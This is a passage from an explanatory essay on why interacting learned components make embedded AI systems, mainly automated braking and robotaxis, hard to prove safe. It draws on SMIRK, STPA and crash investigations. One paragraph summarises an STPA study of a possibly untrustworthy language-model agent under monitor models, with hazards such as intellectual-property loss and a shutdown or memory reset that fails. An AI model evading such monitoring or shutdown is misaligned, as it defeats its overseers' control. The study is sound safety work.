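# Why interactions between learned components make embedded AI systems hard to prove safe

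## How engineers argue that a system made of parts is safe

An embedded AI system is a machine or control system, such as a car, an aircraft, a robot or a medical device, that contains one or more learned components. A learned component, usually a neural network, gets its behaviour from fitting a model to data rather than from rules an engineer wrote. Many of these machines now contain several neural networks that pass outputs to one another and control a physical process. Safety engineers' established method for complicated machines is to state what each part must do, check that each part does it, and infer that the whole is safe. Researchers disagree about how far this inference holds when some of the parts are learned, and about what could replace it.

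Automatic emergency braking is a convenient example because it is small and common. According to *Automakers meet final goal of automatic braking commitment* (2026), a report from the Insurance Institute for Highway Safety, 20 manufacturers now fit it to nearly all the vehicles of up to 10,000 pounds that they sell in the United States. One version has five parts. A camera photographs the road. A perception network, the learned component, turns each image into a list of objects and their positions. A tracker links detections from successive images into paths and speeds. A planner calculates whether a collision is coming and when to brake, and the brakes slow the car.

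*Ergo, SMIRK is Safe* (Borg, Henriksson and colleagues, 2022) provides the full safety documentation for a system of this kind, because researchers had no open example to study. SMIRK is an emergency braking system for pedestrians that runs only in a simulator, and its parts run in a slightly different order. When the radar tracks an object that the car would hit in less than 4 seconds, the software passes the latest camera image to a neural network that looks for a pedestrian. Another neural network checks whether the image resembles the training data, and a small set of hand-written rules rejects impossible detections, such as a pedestrian in mid-air. The car brakes, always at full power, only if a detected pedestrian passes these checks.

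### Hazards and requirements

A hazard is a system state that, with unfavourable conditions in the world, leads to an accident. A car closing on a pedestrian whom its perception network has missed is in a hazardous state even if the pedestrian jumps clear. Hazard analysis is the systematic search for such states and their causes, and the textbook chapter *Safety* describes two directions for it. Forward analysis starts from a mistake in a part: the network loses a pedestrian for half a second, so what happens to the track, and then to the braking decision? Backward analysis starts from the hazard and works towards causes, so that "the car did not brake" branches into a missed detection, a dropped track, a wrong distance, a late planner or a worn brake pad. Neither direction guarantees a complete list. (Some safety engineers prefer to start from the control structure of the whole system, for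 reasons that belong to the view that interactions are the main danger.)

The hazard workshop for SMIRK identified two hazards. In a *missed pedestrian*, the system fails to brake when it should. Borg and colleagues rated the severity very high, but also rated the controllability high because the driver can still brake. In *ghost braking*, the car brakes for no reason, which can also be fatal, and the driver has almost no chance to counteract it. A detector that fires on weaker evidence misses fewer pedestrians but causes more ghost braking. Ghost braking also happens on real roads. The trucking magazine Land Line, in *NHTSA: Automatic emergency braking ‘has not progressed’ as expected* (2026), describes a federal investigation into certain Freightliner trucks after 18 complaints of braking with no obstacle present. Some of those trucks came to a complete stop in the travel lane.

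A system can count as safe while still carrying some risk. The National Academies' *Machine Learning for Safety-Critical Applications* (2025), a consensus report by an American expert committee, defines risk by how often a harm occurs and how severe it is. It calls a system safe when its risk is below the level that society tolerates in that setting.

Engineers use the hazards to derive a specification, which states what a component must do for every input it may receive. SMIRK's top-level requirement is that the system shall brake if and only if a collision with a pedestrian is imminent, which covers both missed pedestrians and ghost detections. Borg and colleagues then turned both parts of this requirement into numerical limits for the pedestrian recognition component. Within 50 m, the component may miss at most 7% of pedestrians. Within 80 m, in 99% of sequences of five consecutive images,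 it may miss a pedestrian in no more than one image.

The original requirement was an "if and only if" statement, but the requirements derived from it are percentages, so somebody has to argue that meeting them satisfies the original. Meeting one of these limits also doesn't guarantee meeting another. A detector that missed 7% of images, with each miss independent of the last, would stay within the one-in-five limit in only about 96% of sequences, so the limit on sequences is stricter.

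### Verification, validation and the safety case

Verification means checking whether a system meets its requirements, while validation means checking whether a system that meets them is safe in the conditions where it will be used. The automotive standard ISO 21448, known as SOTIF, deals with hazards that arise without a malfunction. As Borg and colleagues summarise the standard, verification covers the hazardous scenarios that developers already know, and validation involves searching for unknown ones and estimating how likely a car is to encounter those that remain.

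American law illustrates the gap between the two. *Standard No. 127; Automatic emergency braking systems for light vehicles*, in the Code of Federal Regulations, requires a car to brake for a pedestrian at any speed between 10 and 73 km/h. It also limits how hard the car may brake in a false-activation test that uses a steel plate of the kind road crews lay over trenches. The tests take place on a dry, uniform surface, between 0 and 40 °C, without rain or fog, and no test run may pass beneath a bridge, gantry or overhead sign. Yet Land Line reports that truck drivers have complained to regulators about automatic braking triggered by the shadow of an overpass. Heavy trucks fall outside this standard, but cars drive under the same bridges. A system can therefore pass every prescribed test without being tested on overpass shadows, which are left to validation.

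Present systems struggle even with the prescribed tests. *Trump's Transportation Department Extends Automatic Emergency Braking Mandate by Two Years* (2026) describes a November 2026 proposal by NHTSA, the US road-safety regulator, to move the main deadline from September 2029 to September 2031. In NHTSA's earlier preliminary tests, 2025 models had trouble consistently avoiding contact at high speed and in low light.

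A safety case collects all this into one document. *A Structured Approach to Safety Case Construction for AI Systems* (Lee, Zhu and colleagues, 2026) defines it as a structured argument, supported by evidence, that a system is acceptably safe in a given context of operation. Engineers start with a top claim ("this car's emergency brake is acceptably safe on these roads") and break it into smaller claims about components, development processes and operating conditions, until each is small enough to support with a test result, a proof or an inspection record. These documents grow quickly. The safety case for SMIRK relies on 34 artefacts, even though it covers only one component operating on an otherwise empty country road in a simulator.

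Breaking the overall safety claim into smaller claims is also the weak point of the argument. Evidence supports the smallest claims, and the overall claim follows from them only if the reasoning that joins them is sound.

### Why failure rates are not enough for software

For mechanical and electrical parts, engineers can often use arithmetic to join the safety arguments for each part into one for the whole system. Manufacturers can measure how often brake pads wear out or valves stick. If each of two valves fails once in a thousand demands, and the failures are independent, both fail about once in a million demands.

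Hardware failures are random, with rates that engineers can measure. Software does not wear out, and its failures are systematic, which in the automotive standard ISO 26262 means that they have a definite cause that only a change to the design, its documentation or something similar can remove. For example, a planner with an error in one branch of its code will fail whenever the traffic leads into that branch, and a backup computer running the same program will fail at the same moment. In *Toward Comprehensive Risk Assessments and Assurance of AI-Based Systems*, Khlaaf (2023) centres her objection to hardware methods in AI safety on this distinction. She holds that methods built on random part failure suit machine-learning models even less well than they suit ordinary software.

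If the fault lies in the design, engineers naturally try to fix it by writing down exactly what the design must do and showing that it does so. This is why safety arguments came to rely so heavily on specifications.

### Contracts, and one inference from parts to whole

A contract specifies what a component assumes about its inputs and surroundings, and what it guarantees when those assumptions hold. *Specifying and Analyzing Networked and Layered Control Systems Operating on Multiple Clocks* (2024) compares it to a component's datasheet. The idea came from program verification. *Some Algebraic Aspects of Assume-Guarantee Reasoning* (2023) traces it through Floyd–Hoare logic, the work of Abadi and Lamport, and Meyer's "design by contract" to Benveniste and colleagues, who adapted it to machines that combine software with physical processes.

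The formal definition is short. Write M for the set of all behaviours that component M can show, A for the behaviours that satisfy the assumption, and G for those that satisfy the guarantee. As *Stochastic Assume-Guarantee Contracts for Cyber-Physical System Design Under Probabilistic Requirements* (2017) puts it, M satisfies the contract when

M ∩ A ⊆ G,

that is, when every behaviour of M that respects the assumption also meets the guarantee. Where the assumption fails, the contract puts no limit at all on what M does.

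Compositional analysis means inferring a property of the whole from properties established separately for the parts. Here is a small case with conventional parts only. A distance sensor has this contract: if an obstacle is in view and within 100 m, the reading is within 1 m of the true distance. The braking controller, together with its brakes, has another. It assumes

- readings within 1 m of the truth,
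- a speed of at most 20 m/s (72 km/h),
- a stationary obstacle, in view since it was 100 m away,
- a dry road, on which the brakes deliver at least 8 m/s² of deceleration.

The controller guarantees that the car stops before the obstacle. It brakes fully at the first reading of 30 m or less, and full braking begins no more than 0.2 seconds after the last reading above 30 m.

We can check the controller against its contract by starting from that last reading above 30 m, when the true distance was more than 29 m. In 0.2 seconds the car covers at most 4 m, which leaves more than 25 m. Stopping from speed v at deceleration a takes a distance of v²/(2a), here 400/16 = 25 m, so the car stops short of the obstacle. This proof doesn't depend on how the sensor works. Whoever builds the sensor shows separately that its error stays within 1 m, and that guarantee *discharges* the controller's first assumption,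 meaning that it no longer has to be taken on trust. Together, the two results show that the whole car stops in time, given the remaining assumptions about the speed, the obstacle and the road.

A supplier can swap in a sensor with an error of half a metre without redoing the proof, because the new sensor's contract is stronger than the old one's. Contracts also let separate teams work in parallel. *Pacti* (2023), which presents a software tool for calculating with contracts, describes independent design as finding a set of contracts whose composition satisfies the top-level requirement.

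This inference has requirements that are easy to miss. Each part needs a specification, because the inference works by combining specifications. Each assumption about an input must be covered by an upstream part's guarantee. Engineers must also know the interface in detail, including its delays. If the sensor's reading is a tenth of a second old when it arrives, the car has moved 2 m since the reading was taken, and a reading that was correct then now breaks the 1 m assumption. Some assumptions concern the physical surroundings, which no supplier can guarantee, so engineers must rely on a model. On a wet road that limits braking to 5 m/s², the same car could reach the obstacle at about 12 m/s even though both components meet their contracts.

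### The learned part, the loop and the operating conditions

When the camera and the perception network replace the distance sensor, the controller's proof needs a datasheet that bounds the error for every image the camera may deliver. Training does not produce such a bound. A training algorithm, not an engineer, adjusted the network's parameters, often millions of them, to reduce a "loss function", a measure of its errors on labelled example images. The National Academies note that even zero loss on those examples would not guarantee zero loss on new images. For SMIRK, Borg and colleagues generated 616 simulated scenarios for each of eight human figures, used three of the figures for development and kept five for testing. The National Academies describe the training examples as the component's specification, a difficulty discussed in full under the view about missing specifications.

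The braking system also works in a closed loop, which means that its actions change the world and so change its next inputs. When the car brakes, it slows, its nose dips, and the next image shows the road from a slightly different angle. If the network misses a pedestrian, the next image shows that pedestrian closer. A fixed set of test images doesn't capture these effects, and in SMIRK's data collection the simulated car always stood still while the figures moved. Borg and colleagues therefore also ran the complete system in the simulator, arguing that many safety violations do not show up in tests of the model alone.

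Engineers limit the task by declaring an operational design domain, which is the set of conditions, such as roads, weather, speeds and lighting, in which a system is meant to operate. SMIRK's domain is a rural single-lane asphalt road in clear daylight, at no more than 70 km/h, with no other traffic and at most one pedestrian, who either stands still or moves at a constant speed in a constant direction. The last restriction matters because SMIRK calculates the time to a collision by assuming that car and pedestrian both keep their present motion. Engineers put assumptions about the surroundings in the operational design domain when no component can ensure that they hold. This makes the safety argument possible, but it moves part of the burden to whoever must ensure that the car stays inside the domain or notice when it has left.

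Engineers disagree about why systems with learned components are hard to prove safe and what to do about it. Some safety engineers hold that interactions between parts were the main danger long before cars used neural networks. Others blame learning itself, because it removes the specifications and clean interfaces that the braking proof relied on. Developers who train all the networks together reply that joint training lets each part adapt to the errors of the rest. Some specialists in formal verification expect to rebuild the proofs in a form that learned parts can satisfy. Others would leave those parts unproved and surround them with runtime monitors, which are simple components that check the system while it runs and can override it or switch to a safe fallback. Still others argue that a long enough operating record can support the safety case where analysis of the parts cannot.

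## The view that interactions, not faulty parts, have always been the main danger

On a wet road, the car in the braking example could hit the obstacle even though its sensor and controller both met their contracts. One school of safety researchers holds that serious accidents in complicated machines increasingly happen this way, and that they did so long before cars had neural networks. They see safety as a property of the whole machine in its surroundings, and think that checking the parts one at a time, however carefully, misses the main danger.

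### Accidents in which no part fails

The sociologist Charles Perrow gave this view its best-known form in *Normal Accidents* (1984), which grew out of his work on the Three Mile Island nuclear accident. Perrow argued that systems that combine two properties will eventually produce accidents that nobody foresaw from a list of the parts. The first property is interactive complexity, which means that parts affect one another in ways the designers did not plan and the operators cannot easily see. The second is tight coupling, which means that the system has so little slack that one event follows another before anyone can step in. He called the resulting accidents "normal" because they are inherent in the design, even if they are rare. He was also sceptical of added safety devices, because each is another part that can interact with the rest.

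Nancy Leveson, an engineer at MIT, accepts much of this diagnosis but thinks engineers can do something about the problem. In *Engineering a Safer World* (2011) she separates reliability from safety. A part is reliable if it keeps meeting its specification, but a machine made of reliable parts can still kill people if the specifications, taken together, allow it. She describes an accident as a failure of control, in which either nothing in the machine or the organisation around it was responsible for keeping the system out of a hazardous state, or whatever was responsible lacked the information to do so.

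Leveson often cites the loss of NASA's Mars Polar Lander on 3 December 1999. The plan was for the lander to descend on its engines and shut them down when sensors in its legs registered the ground. The legs unfolded about 1,500 m up, and the jolt of unfolding could produce a brief signal that looked just like a touchdown. The flight software was already reading the sensors by then, because the designers wanted a steady load on the processor, and it stored any touchdown signal that it received. At 40 m it began to act on the stored value. If a false signal was waiting there, the software shut the engines down at once, with the lander falling at about 13 m/s. Martian gravity is about 3.7 m/s², so after a further 40 m the lander would hit the ground at

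√(13² + 2 × 3.7 × 40) ≈ 22 m/s,

against a planned touchdown speed of about 2.4 m/s.

The lander sent no data during its descent, so the review board could name this only as the most probable cause. If the board was right, no part broke, because the sensors detected movement of the legs and the software stopped the engines on a touchdown signal. Some engineers knew that unfolding the legs could set off the sensors and expected the software to ignore the false signal, but this was not in the software's requirements. A test of the unfolding legs might have exposed the problem, but a wiring error hid the false signal, and the engineers did not repeat the test after correcting the wiring.

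One could object that a requirement is a part of the design like any other, and that here the requirements were faulty. The software did violate an instruction in a higher-level document not to use the sensor data until the last stretch of the descent. Leveson would mostly agree. She argues that software accidents tend to happen this way, when the code meets its requirements but those requirements leave out some fact about another part of the system.

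Telephone engineers faced a milder version, which they named the feature interaction problem. Suppose a customer has both call waiting and call forwarding. Each works as specified until a second call arrives while the customer is talking. Call waiting requires the exchange to alert the customer, while call forwarding requires it to send the call to another number. Neither specification mentions the other feature, so the outcome may depend on which software reacts first. Engineers have to notice that the two features can conflict before they can decide which takes priority. Reviewing features one at a time examines none of the 435 pairs or 4,060 triples in a system with 30 features.

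The lander and the telephone exchange are both cases of emergent interaction, which is system behaviour that arises from how parts affect one another and can't be seen by examining any part alone. But famous cases are a biased sample, because engineers already catch most faulty parts through inspection and testing, so the accidents that still happen tend to involve whatever those methods miss. This pattern supports Leveson's advice about where to look next, but it doesn't show that faulty parts no longer matter, least of all in a new kind of machine whose parts nobody yet knows how to inspect.

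### STPA on the emergency brake

Leveson's method for finding such interactions in advance is System-Theoretic Process Analysis, or STPA. Like backward analysis, it begins with hazards, but the analyst then examines how each command that controls the machine could become dangerous, whether or not anything has failed. Mylius (2025) sets out the method's four stages in *Systematic Hazard Analysis for Frontier AI using STPA*. He points out that older methods treat a hazard as a source of harm that typically arises from a failed component, whereas STPA defines it as a state of the system, the definition used so far in the braking example.

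In the first stage, the analysts name the losses they want to prevent and the hazards that lead to them. For the emergency brake, the loss is death or injury, and the hazards are the two from the SMIRK workshop, the missed pedestrian and ghost braking. The analysts then turn each hazard into a constraint, for example that the car must not brake hard when the road ahead is clear.

Next, the analysts draw the control structure, a diagram of who or what gives commands and what information comes back. The braking software commands the brakes, and the driver uses the pedals and the steering wheel. The software receives information about the road from camera images processed by the perception network and then the tracker, so the learned component is part of the feedback path. The diagram can also include, at higher levels, the engineers who choose the detection threshold and the managers who approve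 each software release, because a controller in STPA may be a person, a team or a program.

The third stage takes every command in the diagram and asks four questions about it. For the command "brake", the answers look like this:

| How the command can be unsafe | On the emergency brake |
|---|---|
| It does not come | A pedestrian is in the car's path and the software does not brake |
| It comes and causes a hazard | The road is clear, a truck is close behind, and the car brakes fully |
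| It comes at the wrong time | The software brakes after the car has passed the last point from which it could stop |
| It lasts for the wrong time | The software releases the brakes while the pedestrian is still in the path |

At this stage the analysts do not consider causes or existing safeguards. They examine causes in the last stage, when they write loss scenarios, which describe how each unsafe command could occur.

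Readers who think only about missed detections could easily overlook the bottom row of the table. Suppose a simple system estimates distance from the height at which the pedestrian's feet appear in the image, assuming the car is level. The camera sits 1.4 m above the road. The car is travelling at 20 m/s, and the software brakes whenever the estimated time to a collision is below 2 seconds, or 40 m at this speed. At that distance the feet are about 2° below the horizontal. When the car brakes, its nose dips by 1°, and the feet now appear only 1° below the camera's centre line. The software calculates a distance of 80 m and a time to collision of 4 seconds, so it releases the brakes. The nose comes up, the estimate falls, and the software brakes again. The brakes stay on only once the pedestrian is about 27 m away. By the earlier calculation, a car still close to its original speed needs up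 to 29 m to stop.

The network found the feet in every image, the distance formula is exact for a level car, and the braking software followed its rule. A test on photographs from a stationary car would show nothing wrong. Once the analysts have written the scenario down, the remedy is fairly clear. The system can hold the brakes on until the car has stopped or the driver takes over, or it can measure the dip and correct for it. STPA gives no probabilities and doesn't guarantee that somebody will think of the dipping nose, but it does require analysts to ask what happens if braking ends too soon.

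Mylius applied STPA to a very different system, an AI company that uses a language-model agent of unknown trustworthiness for its internal research. He concentrated on the unauthorised loss of the company's intellectual property. His control structure includes the agent, other models that monitor it, a human auditor, the software that passes work between them, and the developers who can shut everything down. He started from 18 hazards and found several unsafe versions of each command he examined, including a shutdown that comes too late and a reset of the agent's memory that does not take effect. He concludes that STPA can reveal causes that unstructured workshops may miss, and proposes it as a supplement to the checks that AI companies already use.

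He worked from a published sketch of such a deployment, so the exercise shows that the method generates plausible scenarios, but not that it prevents incidents. He cites better evidence of prevention from a pilot at Google, where two engineers working part-time for five months found defects in a service. Google judged that finding them earlier would probably have prevented at least four major incidents.

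### Tempe, 2018: a label, a track and a pause

In each of the publicly documented driving cases, one can blame interactions between components, but one can also argue that a better perception component would have prevented the trouble. These explanations can both be true, because if an accident needs several conditions at once, removing any one of them prevents it. It is therefore useful to ask what each repair would have achieved alone and which repairs would also help prevent future accidents.

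On the night of 18 March 2018, an Uber self-driving test car killed Elaine Herzberg as she walked a bicycle across a road in Tempe, Arizona, away from any crosswalk. The US National Transportation Safety Board (NTSB) reported on the crash in *Collision Between Vehicle Controlled by Developmental Automated Driving System and Pedestrian* (2019). The car's radar detected her about 5.6 seconds before impact, according to Transport Topics' *Self-Driving Uber in Crash Wasn’t Designed to See Jaywalkers*. At the car's speed, she was then about 100 m away, which left ample room to stop.

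The software first labelled her a vehicle and then switched several times between labels, including "bicycle" and "other". According to *Blind Spot*, a summary from the education company DeepLearning.AI, the system reset its tracking every time the label changed. After a reset, the tracker had no earlier positions to calculate her speed and direction from, so the prediction software relied on its assumptions about each class. It assumed that an "other" object would stand still and that a vehicle would keep to its lane, and under neither assumption would she cross in front of the car. Yet a person walking at an ordinary pace of 1.4 m/s covers more than 5 m in four seconds, which is more than the width of a traffic lane. If the system had kept her successive positions in one track, they would have shown where she was going.

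In contract terms, the tracker assumed that each object keeps one label, but the perception component never guaranteed this. Each choice was reasonable on its own, since a classifier should revise its label when it gets a better view, and a tracker that joined the histories of two different objects would produce nonsense.

Herzberg was partly in the car's lane 1.5 seconds before the impact, and the software planned to steer around what it treated as a motionless obstacle. Moments later it identified a moving bicycle on a collision course and dropped that plan. By 1.2 seconds before the impact, Smart Cities Dive reports, it had detected an emergency. Uber's engineers had programmed the software to delay hard braking for one second in this situation, while it checked the hazard and gave the human operator a chance to act. They called this delay action suppression, and they added it because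 they were worried about false alarms, the same problem as the ghost braking in the SMIRK analysis.

A car braking at 8 m/s² from 40 miles per hour, about 18 m/s, slows to about 10 m/s after one second and has less than a third of its kinetic energy left. Uber's car did not brake hard during its one-second pause. It still did not brake hard when the pause ended because, according to Industrial Equipment News' *NTSB Releases Report on Fatal Self-Driving Accident*, the design made no provision for slamming on the brakes merely to soften an unavoidable crash. The two rules worked badly together because the pause used up the time in which hard braking would have done the most good, and the other rule prevented hard braking once a crash was unavoidable.

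The Volvo also had a factory-fitted emergency braking system, which Uber disabled whenever its own computer was driving. One reason Uber gave investigators was that the car's brake unit could not choose between commands from two systems. Telephone engineers were familiar with this kind of problem.

That left the operator, who was watching a video on a mobile device. The NTSB gave her failure to monitor the road and the system as the probable cause. In STPA she belongs in the diagram as a controller, so the analysis has to cover what ensured that she was paying attention, which was very little. Fortune (2019) reports that Uber had cut its test crews from two people to one less than five months earlier, and that its self-driving unit had no standalone safety division or formal safety plan. There had also been warnings. IEEE Spectrum's *NTSB Investigation Into Deadly Uber Self-Driving Car Crash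 Reveals Lax Attitude Toward* reports 37 earlier crashes and incidents with Uber's test cars in autonomous mode, most of them minor.

Uber's own reconstruction gives limited support to the view that perception was to blame. The company told the NTSB that its revised software would have identified Herzberg correctly and begun controlled braking more than 4 seconds before the original impact. But Uber had by then made extensive changes throughout the system, and its claim covers all of them together, so it can't show what a correct label alone would have done. A correct label might also not have been enough, because the design, in the NTSB's words, "did not include a consideration for jaywalking pedestrians". A car that labels a person correctly may still drive on if it assumes that people cross only at crosswalks.

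The record establishes that the sensors detected the pedestrian more than five seconds before the crash, so detection was not the problem. The system lost that time to resets, wrong predictions and a deliberate pause. This favours the interactions view of this crash, although an omitted requirement and an inattentive operator contributed as much as any subtle coupling between modules.

### San Francisco, 2023: a safe manoeuvre in the wrong place

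On 2 October 2023 a human-driven car hit a woman crossing a street in San Francisco and threw her into the path of a driverless taxi from Cruise, then General Motors' robotaxi company. The taxi braked, hit her and stopped. Then it pulled over with the woman underneath, dragging her about 20 feet (6 m). Cruise's lawyers hired the engineering consultancy Exponent to find the technical causes, and Cruise published the findings in January 2024.

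Pulling over was a safety feature, because a car stopped in a traffic lane can cause another crash or hold up an ambulance. Cruise's software cleared the lane after some types of collision and kept the car in place after others, depending on how it classified the collision. Exponent found that the software had the woman's position wrong and classified a frontal impact as a side impact. The car then pulled over, as it was designed to do after a side impact. A wide-angle camera had her feet and lower legs in view, but the perception software neither classified nor tracked her. The taxi finally stopped because the software detected a mismatch in its wheel speeds and attributed it to a vehicle fault.

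The case for blaming perception is stronger here than in Tempe, because a part of the system produced a false output, and the dragging would not have happened if that output had been right. The reply from the systems side is that the pull-over manoeuvre assumed nobody was under the car, and no part had the job of checking that assumption. Even when software can't determine what the car has just hit, it can follow a rule to stay put until someone looks. In November 2023, Cruise recalled 950 vehicles and changed the software's response to a crash so that they would remain stationary in a case like this one.

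Exponent's findings therefore fit both explanations of that night. They are less informative about the next such accident. A person under a car can be out of every camera's view, where better classification doesn't help but a more cautious rule does. Even that rule depends on perception, because the software must detect that it may have hit a person. Exponent worked for Cruise's lawyers and relied on Cruise's data, so its findings call for some caution, although they were unflattering to Cruise.

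### School buses, 2025–26

American drivers must stop for a school bus that has its red lights flashing and its stop arm out. During the autumn of 2025, Waymo's driverless taxis repeatedly failed to stop or to stay stopped. The Straits Times' *US opens probe into Waymo vehicles over school bus safety violations* reports that the Austin school district documented 19 violations and Atlanta's public schools recorded 6. In one Austin incident, a car stopped briefly and then moved off while a student was still crossing.

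Waymo's explanation in NHTSA's *Part 573 Safety Recall Report 25E084* (2025) describes something close to a textbook feature interaction. The cars had a feature to stop them from obstructing priority vehicles, including public buses and school buses. On 20 August 2025, Waymo released a software version with a new method for predicting what other road users intended to do. After that, a car yielding to a school bus that had stopped to load or unload children sometimes calculated that it was obstructing the bus, and drove on to get out of its way. The priority-vehicle feature had been in the software for some time before the release without causing this behaviour.

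Waymo changed one component, and an older feature began to produce illegal driving. Engineers call such dependence entanglement when the components are learned, but Waymo did not specify in its recall report which of these were. The first incident that Waymo traced to the problem happened on 22 September 2025. Its engineers found the mechanism in October while investigating a rise in such incidents, and Waymo updated all 3,067 affected vehicles between 5 and 17 November. The updated software gives staying stopped for a school bus priority over getting out of its way. Waymo filed the recall on 10 December, linking 12 traffic citations to the behaviour and reporting no collisions.

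On the morning of 12 January 2026, eight weeks after the update was complete, another Waymo car passed a school bus in Austin, but this time the error came about differently. NTSB's preliminary account, *Automated Driving System-Equipped Vehicle Passed School Bus Loading Student Passengers* (2026), describes an empty car that approached the bus from the opposite direction and was the first vehicle to stop. It then sent a query to remote assistance, the staff who advise the cars from a distance, asking "is this a school bus with active signals?" An agent in Novi, Michigan, answered "No", although the bus's red lights were flashing and its stop arms were out, and the car drove past. Five other vehicles passed the bus during the same stop, four before the Waymo car and one after it.

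In STPA's terms, the agent was a controller who gave a permission in a context where it was unsafe. Analysts would next ask why. The picture may have been poor or late, the wording of the question may have invited a quick reply, and the software may have given one person's answer more weight than the flashing lights in front of the car. The preliminary account does not settle any of this, but it does establish that the car had already stopped and that it set off again after a consultation meant to make it safer. Perrow's suspicion of added safeguards seems reasonable here.

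There is also a reasonable case for blaming perception. A car that could reliably read a school bus's signals would not have needed to ask. Fox 7 Austin's *Austin ISD parents concerned after Waymo cars caught illegally passing school buses* reports Waymo's statement that it had collected data with the school district on "various light patterns and conditions", which suggests that Waymo saw recognition as at least part of the problem. NewsNation's *Waymo vehicles illegally pass school buses 19 times this year, videos show* describes videos that also support this view. In some, a car stops and then goes round the bus, which is consistent with the recall report. In others, it passes the first stop arm, halts abruptly beside the bus and then passes the second, which looks more like late recognition than a mistaken decision to yield.

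The Austin school district asked Waymo to keep its cars off the road at times when children were getting on and off buses. Topka, who directs NHTSA's defects office, wrote to ask the company whether it had done so or planned to. This possible remedy involves neither perception nor the interaction that Waymo repaired. It would constrain the whole system, which is the kind of constraint STPA is supposed to produce, and it would work whatever the cause of the violations turned out to be.

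Philip Koopman, a safety engineer, complained in *The Waymo School Bus Problem* that the public had twice heard that the fault was fixed while the violations continued. On 6 November 2026, NHTSA opened a recall query to examine whether Waymo's recall remedy was adequate and what caused the incidents that came after it. Most of the incidents NHTSA had identified in its earlier investigation happened after 17 November 2025, when Waymo finished the update. The query was still open in early December 2026.

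That majority is hard to interpret because the two periods differ in length. The faulty release was in wide use for about two months, from mid-September to mid-November 2025, while the period after the remedy had lasted almost a year by the time NHTSA opened its query. More incidents could fall in the longer period even if the weekly rate had dropped sharply. Waymo says that it has had no citations since March 2026, though Audacy's *NTSB investigating another event involving a Waymo vehicle illegally passing an Austin* reports that the NTSB is also looking at an incident on 25 March. Human drivers also pass school buses illegally, and the Austin district mailed out more than 6,700 school-bus citations in the months after August 2025. Without the distances driven and the number of buses met, these figures cannot show whether Waymo or human drivers are worse, a problem that affects most evidence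 from operating experience.

Even so, this sequence is more informative than the other two cases, because it shows what happened after a company repaired one cause. According to Waymo, an interaction between two pieces of software caused some of the violations. More violations followed the repair, so there is at least one further cause, which on 12 January involved a person in Michigan. NHTSA is trying to find out how many of the later incidents came from poor recognition, mistaken advice or some other interaction. The NTSB has not yet determined a probable cause, and Koopman, in *NTSB Investigates Waymo School Bus Incidents*, expected its final report to take 12 to 24 months.

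### If the view is right

On this view, learned components make an old problem worse. A trained classifier changes its labels in patterns that nobody wrote down, so the software that receives the labels must handle many more sequences than its designers imagined, as Uber's tracker had to. Developers also replace learned components often, and an update that improves one can disrupt working software. Both problems existed in ordinary programs, but now arise faster and in more places.

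Many of the repairs look ordinary, which is the best evidence that the difference is only one of degree. A tracker can keep an object's history when its label changes. A taxi that may have hit someone can stay where it is, and a car that has stopped for a school bus can keep waiting for it. An engineer could write each of these rules without knowing how a neural network works, and could have written them before the accident if someone had raised the question during the analysis.

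A more accurate perception network therefore gives a developer only limited assurance. Missing fewer pedestrians is worthwhile, but it does not show what the tracker does with a label that flickers, or what the planner does during a one-second pause. The safety case needs separate claims about both. Because changing one component can make an unchanged one misbehave, the developer also has to reanalyze the control structure and retest the complete vehicle for each release, which is expensive for a company that updates its cars every few weeks. Khlaaf, who objected to importing hardware failure rates into AI safety, recommends STPA for much the same reason, as a way to study what arises when subsystems interact.

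All of this depends on analysts being able to describe what passes between the parts. Uber's engineers could have asked what would happen if the label changed from "vehicle" to "other", because both labels had clear meanings and the tracker's response was a rule that someone could read. STPA is much harder to apply when one network passes another a long list of numbers that no engineer has defined, and the second network's response is also learned.

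## The view that learned components remove what compositional analysis depends on

Some machine-learning researchers think that learning causes a deeper problem than overlooked interactions. The braking proof worked because each part had a specification and a guarantee that held for every input it might receive, and because a supplier could replace the sensor without disturbing the controller. These researchers think a learned component usually lacks all of these properties, so even a complete list of the interactions would not let engineers infer that the whole system is safe from guarantees about its parts.

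### Nobody can specify a pedestrian in pixels

To give the perception network a contract like the distance sensor's, an engineer must specify what it has to do for every image. She could define this in terms of the scene, requiring the output to include a box around every pedestrian in view within 50 m. This is clear enough if she also specifies whether people in wheelchairs and people on advertising posters count as pedestrians. However, the network receives only an array of numbers, so to check it against this requirement, she would need to know which arrays a camera can produce when a pedestrian is in view within 50 m, for every posture, coat and angle of the sun. Nobody has such a description. She could instead write the rule in terms of the numbers, but a complete rule of that kind would itself be a pedestrian detector, which would make the network unnecessary.

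*Hidden Technical Debt in Machine Learning Systems* (Sculley, Holt et al., 2015) argues that engineers need machine learning exactly when they cannot express the desired behaviour in program logic without relying on data. If so, a more diligent team could not have supplied the missing specification, because engineers use learned components where they cannot write one.

In practice, a set of labelled examples takes the place of a written specification, which is why the National Academies call the training examples the component's specification. This substitute is always incomplete. A 32-by-32-pixel greyscale image with 256 brightness levels has about 10^2466 possible values. Nearly all of them are meaningless noise, but no one can write down a rule that separates out the meaningful ones. SMIRK's scenarios contained eight human figures, and nothing in them determines what the network should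 do with a ninth who is pushing a pram. Developers can add prams if somebody notices this gap, but they can't list the gaps that nobody has noticed.

Many different networks can also fit the same training examples. In *Underspecification Presents Challenges for Credibility in Modern Machine Learning* (2020), D'Amour and colleagues trained image classifiers with the same procedure, changing only the random numbers at the start. The classifiers did about equally well on ordinary test images, but their scores differed more on deliberately degraded images. The training data had not determined how the classifiers should behave on those images, so their behavior depended on the random starting numbers.

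Developers do write what they call specifications for learned models. *MLTEing Models* (Maffey, Dotterrer and colleagues, 2023) presents a tool for agreeing and checking requirements for these models, and cites a survey that found no method designed for specifying the requirements of machine-learning systems. A specification in this tool is a list of properties to measure, such as how well the model does its task and how much computing its training needs. The sample report checks whether accuracy exceeds 0.85. Such a list helps a team decide whether to accept a model, but it does not specify what the model will do with any particular image, which is what the braking controller's assumption was about.

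### A good average is not a guarantee

Suppose the perception network detects the pedestrian in 99% of test images. The test set has 100 pedestrians, each in 100 images, so the network misses 100 times in 10,000. It might miss each pedestrian once, in which case a tracker that can continue a path through one missed detection could still follow everyone. Or it might detect 99 of the pedestrians in all their images and miss the hundredth every time, perhaps because of an unusual coat. The car would then have no warning of that pedestrian.

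The average is the same in both cases, and adding a requirement about consecutive images, as SMIRK's developers did, may not distinguish them. If a network always detects 99 pedestrians out of 100 and never detects the other one, it still meets both of the developers' limits, because it misses only 1% of pedestrians and 99% of its sequences have no misses. Stricter limits would make such cases rarer, but an analysis of the planner still could not assume that the network can detect the pedestrian in front of the car.

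The next component may also make the errors matter more than their average frequency suggests. Imagine a planner that looks for a clear path among five, all of them in fact blocked. If the network misses each obstacle with a probability of 1%, independently of the others, at least one path will appear clear in

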